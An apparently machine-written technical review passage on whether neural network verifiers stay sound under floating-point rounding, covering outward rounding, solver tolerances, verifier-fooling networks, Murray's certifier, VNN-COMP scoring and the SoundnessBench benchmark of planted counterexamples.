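GPUPoly as distributed also widens every product to allow for rounding when the network runs. When Murray removed that allowance from the 64-bit version and kept only the outward rounding of the tool's own calculations, no verdict changed. The 32-bit column includes a similar allowance, so it overstates the effect of protecting the verifier's calculations alone. Murray still attributes the collapse mainly to those calculations, because each outward rounding widens the coefficients and the widening compounds during backward substitution.

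According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, outward rounding doubles GPUPoly's memory use and more than doubles the number of floating-point operations. It also rules out the standard matrix multiplication libraries, which don't let the caller control the rounding of each step.

The CPU version of the verifier PyRAT can round outward, but it has to switch the processor's rounding mode frequently, which is slow. In Tsao and Talbot's tests, it solved only one of nine problems within five minutes. PyRAT's GPU version gives no guarantee against rounding errors because it relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that doesn't let the caller choose the rounding direction. This limitation comes from PyTorch rather than the hardware, since Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, provides operations that round up or down, and GPUPoly uses them in its own matrix routines.

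A verifier can also use ordinary floating-point arithmetic and then add a proven bound on the total rounding error. Murray does this in a different kind of certifier, based on a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Computing the matrix norms behind that limit this way took 19.5 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with tens of hours in exact fractions. On the three networks where Murray compared the two methods, the norms for each layer agreed to within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10^−11.

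### Solvers and their tolerances

Many verifiers combine bound propagation with a linear or mixed-integer solver. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record which side of zero an unstable ReLU's input is on, so the program can represent the network exactly. The solver searches for an input that violates the property. If it finds that none exists, the verifier reports a proof.

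These solvers usually work in floating point and accept small violations of their constraints. Suppose a solver with a tolerance of 10^−6 looks for an input of the small network with y ≥ 2 + 10^−7. There is no such input, but the solver may return (1, 1), where y = 2, because it violates the constraint by only 10^−7, which is less than the tolerance. This false counterexample is easy to detect by evaluating the network at (1, 1).

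An error in the other direction is harder to detect because the verifier returns no input to check. The condition y ≥ 2 holds only on the edge x1 = 1, so a small numerical error could lead a solver to conclude that no input satisfies it. The verifier would then report a false proof that y is always below 2. Tolerances make this mistake less likely, but they do not guarantee that the solver's calculations are accurate enough to avoid it.

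In their 2019 paper on symbolic propagation, Yang and colleagues warn that floating-point linear programming solvers can report a solvable system as unsolvable. They name Reluplex, Planet and Sherlock as verifiers exposed to this problem. Rounding the bounds outward does not prevent this error if the final verdict depends on such a solver.

The solver's tolerance on the optimum can also cause errors. A solver typically stops when the best solution it has found is close enough to its bound on the true minimum. That solution's value may be slightly above the minimum, so a verifier that uses it as a lower bound on the margin could report a false proof.

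A verifier can use a linear programming solver without trusting its arithmetic. Along with its answer, the solver can return multipliers that combine the constraints into a bound. Any non-negative multipliers on the inequalities give a valid bound, as with the number γ in INVPROP, so the verifier can recompute the bound from them with outward rounding. Inaccurate multipliers then make the bound looser but not unsound. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had extended mixed-integer solvers to give exact or conservative results, but that these versions were slow and nobody had applied them to neural networks.

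### Two early demonstrations

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes a mixed-integer program to the commercial solver Gurobi. They used networks trained for robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. For each implementation, they found images whose label could be altered by an allowed change, even though MIPVerify certified that no such change existed.

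The numerical discrepancies were tiny, so Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of each original image until it was at the limit of what MIPVerify would certify, to within a factor of 10^−7. The smallest margin around such an image is so close to zero that rounding can change its sign.

These image pairs show that MIPVerify's claims can fail for a running network. The claims may still be true of the real-valued network, because the rounding that changed the label happened in the PyTorch implementation. Another result in the paper is more relevant to bound propagation. If an attacker can choose the network's structure and weights, rounding errors in CROWN's own calculations can make its results wrong.

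Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated a much larger discrepancy in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. They report that the actual robustness of their specially designed networks and the robustness computed by a complete verifier "radically differ". They could also add hidden behaviour to any network without the verifier detecting it. A very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect others are possible.

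Szász and colleagues later ran several verifiers on a network of this kind, using 100 MNIST images. A sound verifier should have certified none of the images.

| Verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepPoly, DeepZ | certified none |
| β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, 64-bit | certified none |
| RefinePoly | certified at least one |
| MIPVerify | certified at least one |
| MN-BaB | certified at least one |
| RefineZono | solver error |

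RefinePoly starts from DeepPoly's bounds and tightens them with a mixed-integer solver. RefinePoly failed but DeepPoly did not, which suggests that the solver caused the error. Szász and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally, noting that only tools that use some form of optimisation were vulnerable to this network.

### Sound solvers since then

At least one mixed-integer verifier, FMIPVerify, presented in 2024, accounts for rounding. According to Murray, it replaces exact floating-point behaviour with intervals of real numbers that enclose it. Its published tests use MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. These tests show that the approach can work, but not that it scales to ordinary image classifiers.

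Tsao and Talbot's JET, from July 2026, treats the network and the negated property as a set of constraints and narrows each variable's interval with outward rounding, without using a mixed-integer solver. It works forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output, so like INVPROP it uses the assumption that the property is false. JET combines this with branch and bound, testing the midpoint of each remaining box before splitting it. If boxes of width 10^−6 or less remain and it has found no counterexample, it returns "unknown".

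JET runs on both CPUs and GPUs. GPUPoly already rounded outward on GPUs, but it had no search to split the problem when the first bounds were inconclusive.

Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a competition benchmark of small networks with known answers. They switched off the other tools' separate searches for counterexamples so that the test covered only the verification methods. JET found counterexamples for two problems and timed out on the other seven. The GPU version of PyRAT reported false proofs for the same two problems. α,β-CROWN also reported false proofs for both on the CPU, while on the GPU it reported a false proof for one and "unknown" for the other.

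These verdicts are wrong, but the experiment does not establish that rounding caused them. A programming error or an unsuitable setting could also have caused them. PyRAT's CPU version, which rounds outward, would have been a useful comparison, but it timed out on both problems. α,β-CROWN gave different answers on the CPU and the GPU, which is consistent with a numerical cause. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved the whole benchmark without an incorrect result, using a mixed-integer solver and a search for counterexamples.

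Tsao and Talbot also compared Gurobi with IBEX, a solver based on outward-rounded intervals, on a system of six trigonometric equations. For three of the six variables, Gurobi's solution lay outside the comparable IBEX interval by about 1 to 3 × 10^−14. This shows that Gurobi's answers are approximate, which is normal for a numerical solver. It is weak evidence about neural network verification, because the test involved no network and no false report of infeasibility.

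### Which verifiers round outward

Published accounts disagree about whether current verifiers account for rounding. Szász and colleagues write that sound methods based on bound propagation, including CROWN, handle floating-point calculations and correctly bound the exact output. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic in their own calculations. Tsao and Talbot say that few verifiers account for rounding.

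The evidence supports Szász and colleagues on DeepZ and DeepPoly but not on the CROWN family. Jia and Rinard had already produced wrong results from CROWN by exploiting its rounding errors. β-CROWN passed the test with the 2021 network, but this doesn't prove that it is sound, because bounds rounded to nearest can still be wide enough to cover the true output of one network.

| Verifier | Does it round outward? |
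|---|---|
| DeepZ, DeepPoly | yes |
| GPUPoly | yes, on GPUs |
| JET | yes, on CPUs and GPUs |
| PyRAT | yes on CPUs, no on GPUs |
| FMIPVerify | it accounts for rounding in its mixed-integer program |
| RefineZono, RefinePoly | yes for the initial bounds, but not in the solver |
| MIPVerify | not in the solver |
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou | no |
| nnenum, CORA, NeVer2, NNV | no |
| Reluplex, Planet, Sherlock | no |

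α,β-CROWN can run in 64-bit arithmetic, where each rounding error is about 500 million times smaller than in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding is then much less likely to cause a false proof on an ordinary network. The bounds are still not sound, however, and someone who controls the weights can choose them so that small errors become large.

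## Bounds for the network as it actually runs

Outward rounding ensures that a verifier's bounds contain the output of the real-valued network. The deployed network also rounds its calculations, so its output can fall outside those bounds.

Suppose the small network had a bias of 2^53 on its output, so that it computed

t = h1 + h2 + 2^53.

At the input (1, 0), h1 and h2 are both 1, and the exact value of t is 2^53 + 2. Software that starts from the bias and adds h1 and h2 one at a time gets 2^53 in 64-bit arithmetic, because 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53 each time. A verifier that adds h1 and h2 first gets 2 and then 2^53 + 2, which needs no rounding, so its lower and upper bounds for this input are both 2^53 + 2. These bounds are exact for the real-valued network, but they exclude the software's result.

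Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, lists the three possible orders:

| Order of addition | 64-bit result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 2^53) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |

### The function that the verifier has to bound

Szász and colleagues call bounds theoretically sound if they contain the full-precision output, and practically sound if they contain the floating-point output in the environment where the network runs. That environment includes the number format, the order of operations and anything that varies at random between runs. Let v(x, e) be the value of a node on the input x in the environment e, and let E be the set of environments in which the network may run. Practical soundness then requires

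l ≤ v(x, e) ≤ u for every x in X and every e in E.

Neither kind of soundness implies the other. In the example, the bounds [2^53, 2^53] are correct for software that starts the sum with the bias, but they do not contain the exact sum.

E usually has many members. A graphics processor may split a long sum among parallel threads and combine the partial sums in whatever order they finish, so two runs on the same input can give slightly different outputs. Software libraries also compute convolutions by different methods, some of which transform the weights and inputs before multiplying them. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that exchange formats such as ONNX, in which developers store and share networks, omit these implementation details. An ONNX file alone therefore does not specify which environment a verifier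 should analyse.

### When intervals cover the running network

Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis is practically sound if it follows the deployed network's order of operations and accounts for its rounding. Suppose two deployed values a and b lie in [l, u] and [l′, u′]. Then a + b is at least l + l′. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the rounded value of a + b is at least l + l′ rounded down. The same argument works for the upper bound and for other operations. The induction over the nodes then works as before, with every rounded operation counted as a node.

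A verifier can safely use a coarser number format than the network, but not a finer one. Every 32-bit number is also a 64-bit number, so an interval rounded outward in 32-bit arithmetic also contains the 64-bit result. A verifier running in 64-bit arithmetic, however, can miss the result of a 32-bit network. For example, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic.

If the order is unknown or varies, the guarantee no longer holds. For a sum of three numbers, a verifier could analyse every order and take the smallest interval that covers all the results. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) represents each order as a binary tree with the numbers at its leaves. There are 3 such trees for three numbers, 15 for four and more than 34 million for ten, while a layer of an image classifier adds hundreds of numbers.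 Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

Szász and colleagues show that sorting the numbers first does not restore the guarantee, even though starting with the largest gave a wide enough interval in the table. If the verifier adds 2^53, −2^53 and 1 with the largest magnitudes first, the first two numbers cancel and the interval is [1, 1], but software that computes (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 gets 0. Starting with the smallest magnitude doesn't work as a general rule either, because that order failed for 2^53, 1 and 1.

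### Why symbolic bounds have the same problem

Symbolic bounds are tight because terms cancel, but the deployed network still performs the operations that cancelled. Suppose a network computes

p = x1 + 2^53, q = p − 2^53.

Backward substitution gives q = x1, so at x1 = 1 both bounds on q are 1. The 64-bit network rounds p to 2^53 and returns q = 0. Interval analysis in the deployed order gives [0, 2], which contains 0, so the looser method is sound here and backward substitution is not. Rounding the coefficients of q = x1 outward would not help, because they are already exact and the error comes from the addition that computes p, which no longer appears in the expression.

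Some verifiers widen their bounds to allow for the network's rounding. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* claims that GPUPoly's results hold for all rounding modes and all orders of execution. According to Murray, GPUPoly moves each product outward to the next floating-point number and uses only its usual outward rounding for the additions.

This is enough for 2^53, 1 and 1, but not for 2^53 and a hundred ones. If the analysis adds the ones first, widening every product lowers the final bound only to 2^53 + 98, but a network that starts from 2^53 and adds the ones one at a time returns 2^53. DeepZ's widening, described in the previous section, is also too small, at about 2 for the last addition. The calculation assumes a particular order inside the verifier, and GPUPoly's order may differ. But a claim about all orders needs a proof that covers sums like this one. Murray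 takes GPUPoly's claim as given, and Szász and colleagues tested the CPU version of DeepPoly rather than GPUPoly.

### Tests on existing verifiers

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in one environment and misbehave in another. The number format triggers the misbehaviour in some networks, and the order of additions triggers it in others. A verifier that analyses the environment where such a network behaves normally can certify it even though the deployed version misclassifies inputs within the certified set.

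The paper reports that every verifier tested was vulnerable to these attacks, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, none of which the 2021 network had fooled.

These results refute the claim that outward rounding alone makes a verdict valid for the deployed network. A verifier whose bounds are meant only for the real-valued network can still be sound, even if the deployed network violates those bounds.

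An attacker designed all of these networks to fail, which requires control of the weights. The tests prove that the verifiers' bounds are not guaranteed to hold, but they do not measure how often an ordinarily trained network would violate them.

### How large the gap is for ordinary networks

*TAO* (2025), a paper on checking the results of floating-point networks, gives the exact form of the previous section's estimate for long sums. If u is the largest relative error of one rounding and (n − 1)u is below 1, the error of adding n numbers in sequence is at most

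γ·(|x1| + … + |xn|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

A bound of this kind holds for any order of addition, as Murray notes for the products and sums in a network layer. The bound can be almost exact. For the sum of 2^53, 1 and 1, it is slightly more than 2, and the actual error is 2.

The next table applies it to 784 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100:

| Format | u | Largest possible error |
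|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2^−53 | about 9 × 10^−12 |
| 32-bit | 2^−24 | about 0.005 |
| 16-bit | 2^−11 | about 62 |

Typical errors are far smaller, because roundings up and down partly cancel. Knowing the order of the additions also allows a tighter bound. If the software adds the numbers in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, each number passes through only 10 additions instead of up to 783, and the worst-case error falls by a factor of about 78 in 32-bit arithmetic.

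Murray looked for actual failures on three image classifiers, using a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. A failure is a pair of inputs that are within the certified distance of each other but get different labels from the running network. Jia and Rinard had found such pairs for complete verifiers, whose robustness limits have no slack. Murray's certifier is incomplete and usually underestimates robustness, so its slack might have absorbed the rounding errors.

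It did not always do so. Murray collected 30 pairs for each network in each format, at these Euclidean distances:

| Format in which the network runs | Distance between the inputs |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 |

The usual test radii for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3, so even the 16-bit failures occur at radii at least 15 times smaller. Murray then searched for failures at the usual radii in 32-bit arithmetic, starting from real test images and allowing only pixel values that an 8-bit image can contain, and found none. The search could have missed some, but most test images passed the certifier's check with a far larger margin than was needed to absorb the rounding error.

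The result changed when Murray altered the weights to add a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel. For the MNIST network the constant was one million. Near that value, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the hidden values. Test accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those approved images, the search found an image within the certified radius that received a different label. The count was 204 for Fashion MNIST (2.5% of the certified images) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%).

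The gap is therefore probably too small to matter at the usual radii for a developer who trained the network and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic. A user who receives a network from someone else cannot assume this, because a verifier that analyzes only the real-valued network cannot distinguish Murray's altered network from the original. The two networks' real-valued outputs are almost the same.

### Fixing the environment

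One remedy is to choose the environment before verification and require the deployed software to use it. E then contains only that environment, and interval analysis in the same format and order is sound. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025), a theoretical paper, takes this approach by defining every sum as added from left to right.

In practice, bounding the network as it actually runs means verifying the code that will run. Manino and colleagues write the network as a C program and give it to software verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic. The program specifies details that an ONNX file omits, provided the compiler does not rearrange them. The largest network in their benchmark has 170,000 parameters, and Murray reports that the software verifiers solve few of the benchmark's problems.

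A fixed environment also restricts deployment. Strict left-to-right addition gives up much of the speed of parallel hardware, and a different library or processor may require a new proof. Such a verdict should be reported with the number format and order of addition it covers, along with the radius of the input ball.

### Fixed-point arithmetic

A fixed-point number is a whole number multiplied by a fixed step, such as 1/256. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains that fixed-point addition works digit by digit with a carry, whereas floating-point addition must first align its operands. Alignment shifts the smaller number to the right and loses any digits that no longer fit. In 2^53 + 1, this removes the entire 1. Fixed-point numbers are already aligned, so addition is exact in any order unless the total exceeds the largest number the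 format can store.

In fixed-point arithmetic, products still need rounding, but the absolute error has a fixed limit. Suppose a layer adds 784 products and stores results in steps of 1/256. Rounding each product to the nearest step gives a total error of at most 784/512, or about 1.5. Keeping every digit until the end and rounding once reduces the limit to 1/512, or about 0.002. Both limits hold for every input and every order of addition, so a verifier can widen the node's interval by whichever limit applies.

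Overflow can make the result depend on the order of addition again. Many fixed-point systems return the largest storable number when a result is too large. With whole numbers from −128 to 127, (100 + 100) − 100 becomes 127 − 100 = 27, but 100 + (100 − 100) is 100. The verifier must therefore show that no partial sum overflows. It can do this by proving that the absolute values of all the terms add up to less than the largest storable number.

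Converting a trained network to fixed point also changes its weights, so the proof has to use the converted network. Szász notes that lower precision makes networks faster but often reduces their accuracy considerably.

### Bounding the distance from the real-valued network

Murray keeps floating-point arithmetic and computes how far the running network can differ from the real-valued one. His certifier starts from an upper bound L on how much the real-valued margin can change per unit of Euclidean distance. If the margin at x exceeds L·ε, it stays positive throughout the ball of radius ε around x.

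No such L exists for the running network in general, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are extremely close. Murray therefore goes from the running network to the real-valued one and back. For any input x′ in the ball,

running margin at x′

≥ real margin at x′ − E_ball

≥ real margin at x − L·ε − E_ball

≥ running margin at x − E_centre − L·ε − E_ball.

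E_centre bounds the rounding error of the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it everywhere in the ball. If the last line is positive for every rival class, the network as it actually runs gives the same label throughout the ball.

Murray computes the error terms layer by layer. If the deviation entering a layer is at most D, the deviation leaving it is at most α·D + β. The factor α is slightly larger than the most the layer can stretch a vector. The term β accounts for the layer's own rounding, and grows with the size of the layer's inputs and the number of terms in each sum.

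To apply this to the small network, let one class have the constant score 2.5 and its rival the score y. At the origin the margin is 2.5, and L is 2. On the disc of radius 1, the real-valued check passes because 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 is positive. The two error terms add up to about 1.2 × 10^−6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.01 in 16-bit. Both totals are less than 0.5, so the running network passes in both formats.

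Larger networks lose more certified cases. The next table gives the percentage of test cases that Murray's 32-bit networks classify correctly and his method certifies. HIGGS is a physics dataset with 28 measurements per case. For the last column, Murray also runs each network in 64-bit arithmetic and replaces some of the worst-case estimates with the measured values. The method remains sound.

| Test set | Real-valued check | Running network, worst case | Running network, with measurements |
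|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

Murray traces the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the size of the inputs relative to the certified radius. The rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, which is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers.

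The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the usual radii for the three altered networks. At 16 bits, it certified nothing for any of the networks. With 3,072 inputs, as for CIFAR-10, n·u is 1.5 in that format, so the worst-case bound on the first layer is useless.

GPUPoly loses much more when it has to account for 32-bit execution. Murray modified it to calculate in 64-bit arithmetic but widen each product by a 32-bit rounding error. Its result fell from 49.43% to 17.49% on Fashion MNIST and from 41.26% to 3.00% on CIFAR-10, even though the modification does not fully cover the rounding of additions. GPUPoly's allowances again compound during backward substitution, whereas Murray subtracts one total from the final margin. The comparison is limited because GPUPoly analysed a box inside Murray's Euclidean ball, and the networks were trained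 with a method designed for his kind of certificate.

Murray's guarantee rests on several assumptions about the running network:

- It consists of fully connected layers, and its activations need no rounding. ReLU qualifies, but tanh and the sigmoid do not.
- Every operation rounds to nearest in a known format, and very small results keep their remaining digits instead of becoming zero. Murray extends the theory to software that replaces them with zero, as TensorFlow does in 32-bit arithmetic.
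- No operation overflows, which the certifier checks for the whole ball.

The order of addition can be arbitrary. Murray leaves fused operations, special hardware routines and reduced-precision accelerators to future work. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit arithmetic, and modelling this could allow useful 16-bit certificates.

The Szeged group is working on bound propagation that handles changes in the order directly. In February 2026, Szász announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, and said that only they can bound the errors that the group's attacks exploit. Judging by their names, one is an interval version and the other a symbolic one. He said the work was being prepared for publication but gave no figures for tightness or running time, so the verifiers cannot yet be compared with Murray's method.

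## Testing a verifier for unsound bounds

The simplest way to test a verifier's bounds is to run the network on inputs from the input set and compare each node's value with the bounds for that node. A single value outside its node's bounds proves that those bounds are unsound, but finding none doesn't rule out violations on untested inputs.

### Checking every node

Random inputs expose some bugs almost immediately. If the affine rule omits the absolute values, the verifier returns the interval [0, 0] for z2 = x1 − x2 on the small network, and any input with x1 ≠ x2 is a counterexample. If a bug halves the intervals for z1 and z2 to [−1, 1], a test with ten random inputs misses it only about once in a thousand runs.

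Checking the inner nodes catches the halved intervals before they cause a false proof about another output, such as h1 − h2. Checking only the output y would miss them, because the bound on y happens to remain sound.

Checking inner nodes also helps to locate a bug, because a wrong bound at the output could come from any layer. If a node's value lies outside its bounds on some input, while the values of all earlier nodes lie within theirs, the error must be in the computation of this node's own bounds. Correct steps from the earlier bounds would have given bounds that contain the value.

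A test of a symbolic bound needs to compare the bound with the value it bounds at each input tested. For example, the upper bound 2·x1 on y is unsound because y exceeds it on three quarters of the square. A test that compared y only with the bound's maximum of 2 would miss the error, but one that compared y with 2·x1 at the same input would almost certainly find it within a few runs.

A tester can also sample points from the input box of a single bounding rule, which covers points that one network never produces but another might. For example, the endpoint rule's lower bound for SiLU on [−2, 0] is too high at about 63% of the points in that interval.

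ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, compares its computed bounds with sampled runs of the network to detect errors in its implementation, according to Ladner and colleagues' account of the 2026 competition.

Rounding can push a computed value slightly outside bounds that are sound for the real-valued network. Allowing a small tolerance avoids these false alarms, but it also hides any error smaller than the tolerance. Recomputing a suspicious value in exact fractions shows whether it actually violates the bounds for ReLU networks, because they use only addition, multiplication and comparison.

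### How quickly random sampling fails

Suppose a bound is wrong only for inputs in a box that is half as wide as the ball in every dimension. With 25 inputs, a uniformly random point lands in that box with probability (1/2)^25, or about 3 in 100 million. The number of runs needed for an even chance of a hit grows just as fast:

| Number of inputs | Share of the ball | Runs for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
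| 2 | 25% | 3 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 710 |
| 25 | 3 × 10^−8 | 23 million |
| 75 | 3 × 10^−23 | 3 × 10^22 |
| 784 | 10^−236 | 7 × 10^235 |

The shape of the region matters as well as its width. If the bound is wrong whenever one particular pixel is brighter than its original value, half of all random inputs violate the bound, however many pixels the image has. Sampling works poorly when the error appears only for a specific combination of values across many pixels.

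### Searching with gradients

A gradient search looks for the input at which a bound is most likely to fail. To test an upper bound U on a node, it tries to maximise

v(x) − U(x)

where v(x) is the node's value. For a concrete bound, U is a constant. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack for finding counterexamples, works here too, with this difference in place of the classifier's error. A positive difference proves that the bound is unsound. For a lower bound L, the search maximises L(x) − v(x).

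If a bug shrinks the interval for z1 by only 1%, a test with a thousand random inputs would miss it about 90% of the time. A gradient search finds it from any starting point, because z1 always increases with x1 and x2, so the search reaches (1, 1), where z1 is 2. Testing the first affine layer requires no search, because the concretisation formula gives the exact minimum and maximum of each node.

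Deeper nodes are harder to search. A ReLU with a negative input has a gradient of zero, so small changes to its input don't change its output. On the small network, y is constant on the quarter of the square where neither z1 nor z2 is positive, and a search that starts well inside this region never moves. Random restarts help, since ten starting points would all fall there only about once in a million searches. On larger networks, a search can also stop at a local maximum below the highest one. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a bound is sound, although it is stronger evidence than the same number of random inputs.

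### How the yearly competition handles wrong answers

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, checks final verdicts rather than individual bounds, and it finds errors mainly through disagreements between tools. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so if the organisers detected every wrong answer, guessing "proved" would raise a tool's score only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses were right. But a false proof is not penalised if no tool produces a valid counterexample.

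SobolBox, an entry in the 2026 competition, shows how well a tool can score without sound bounds. It samples the network, uses optimisation to search for the smallest and largest outputs, and reports a proof if the range it has found excludes a violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". A correct guess receives the same score as a proof. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues credit SobolBox with 204 proofs and list only two of its results as incorrect or missing a counterexample.

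In 2026 the organisers also tightened their check of counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted an input that violated the specification's constraints by a small amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a "counterexample" to it. Now the input must lie exactly within the input set. The organisers then run the network with a fixed version of the software ONNX Runtime and sort the results into three groups:

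- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any tool that claimed a proof.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer does not count against a tool that claimed a proof.
- Otherwise the answer is incorrect.

A wrong answer can earn points because of the tolerance. For the small network, the property y < 2.00005 is true, because y is never more than 2. If a tool reports a violation at (1, 1), the output there falls short of a violation by 0.00005. This is within the tolerance, so the tool receives the same points as one that proves the property. A false proof also goes unpenalized if the only counterexamples found are within the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference run is a floating-point calculation and may differ from the real-valued network.

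It is hard to judge soundness from the published error counts because they combine incorrect results with missing counterexamples. The counts range from 955 for the new tool Agate to 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. Agate's developer reports that a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. The bug lowered Agate's score but is not evidence of whether its bounds are sound.

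A benchmark with known answers can reveal a verifier's error even if no other tool finds it. Edoardo Manino proposed SAT ReLU, a benchmark that encodes 100 random logical formulas as networks. Half of the formulas have a solution. Each input coordinate ranges from 0 to 1 and represents a variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. An input is a counterexample only if every coordinate is exactly 0 or 1 and the values satisfy the formula. Counterexamples are therefore isolated corners of the input set, and uniform sampling hits them with probability zero. The organisers plan to explore using such known answers to score future competitions.

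### Marabou and the vision transformers

In 2023 a tool reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark, and no competitor could refute it. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark, which used vision transformers, image classifiers built from the attention layers also found in language models. The version that the competition still uses has 200 problems on CIFAR-10 images, each allowing changes of up to 1/255 per pixel.

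The team had removed images for which PGD found a counterexample with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and images that a basic CROWN-like method could easily prove robust. This left problems difficult enough to test what the tools could do, but it also removed the problems most likely to expose a false proof. In 2023 no participant found a counterexample for any of the remaining problems.

Marabou, a verifier built around a logical solver, reported proofs for 100% of the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues write in *SoundnessBench* that these claims were later found to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. The competition's rule for disagreements could not be applied because it requires a valid counterexample, and nobody had one.

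According to its current description, the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. For a separate benchmark based on CIFAR-100 images, the α,β-CROWN team kept problems with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to help detect false proofs. These problems help only when a verifier fails to find the counterexample itself. Most verifiers run an attack before computing bounds, so an easy counterexample ends the run before the bounding code starts.

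### Planting hidden counterexamples

SoundnessBench avoids this problem because ordinary attacks fail to find its planted counterexamples. To build it, Zhou and colleagues train small two-class classifiers. For each network, they draw 20 random inputs with random labels and make sure the balls around them do not overlap. They plant a counterexample in each of ten balls. The other ten are ordinary problems, included so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

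A counterexample is created by changing every coordinate of the original input by 98% to 100% of the radius ε, with a random sign. This puts the new point near one corner of the ball. For a network with 25 inputs, the ball has more than 33 million corners.

The training has two conflicting goals. The network must misclassify the planted points but classify the rest of each ball correctly. The loss is therefore a sum of two terms:

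- **Counterexample term.** This penalises the network until the wrong class leads by a margin of 0.01 at the planted point. Zhou and colleagues cap the margin because a larger lead made counterexamples easier for attacks to find.
- **Robustness term.** In each round of training, PGD looks for inputs in the ball that the network misclassifies, and this term trains the network to classify them correctly.

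When trained on only the newest attack points, the network kept losing its robustness to earlier ones, so the final method trains on the points from the last 300 rounds together. Both this change and the capped margin were necessary. Across four test settings, networks trained with the capped margin averaged between 5.8 and 10 hidden counterexamples out of ten, compared with between 0 and 1.2 without it. Training on the points from only the last one or ten rounds produced none.

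After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked every ball again, using PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps as well as AutoAttack, a collection of several attacks. They discarded any planted problem for which an attack succeeded, which left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. These span 26 networks with nine architectures, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. The benchmark also contains 260 ordinary problems.

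The hidden counterexamples occupy very little space. For one network with 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5, changing each coordinate of a counterexample by about 0.00026 was enough, on average, to restore the correct label. A box extending that far from the counterexample in each direction would fill about 10^−82 of the ball. The actual region may be longer in some directions, but random sampling has no realistic chance of finding it.

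### The false proofs

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and the versions of Marabou from the 2023 and 2024 competitions, allowing 100 seconds per problem. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, splitting on activations and splitting the input set. The next table lists every network with a false proof and one average-pooling network that had none. Where the two modes gave different results, the result for activation splitting comes first.

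| Network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | α,β-CROWN 1 (100%), NeuralSAT 1 (100%) |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | α,β-CROWN 9 (100%) and 6 (67%), NeuralSAT 9 (100%) and 3 (33%) |
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 10 | none |
| Tanh, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | Marabou 2023: 10 (100%) |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | Marabou 2023: 9 (90%) |
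| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | Marabou 2023: 10 (100%) |

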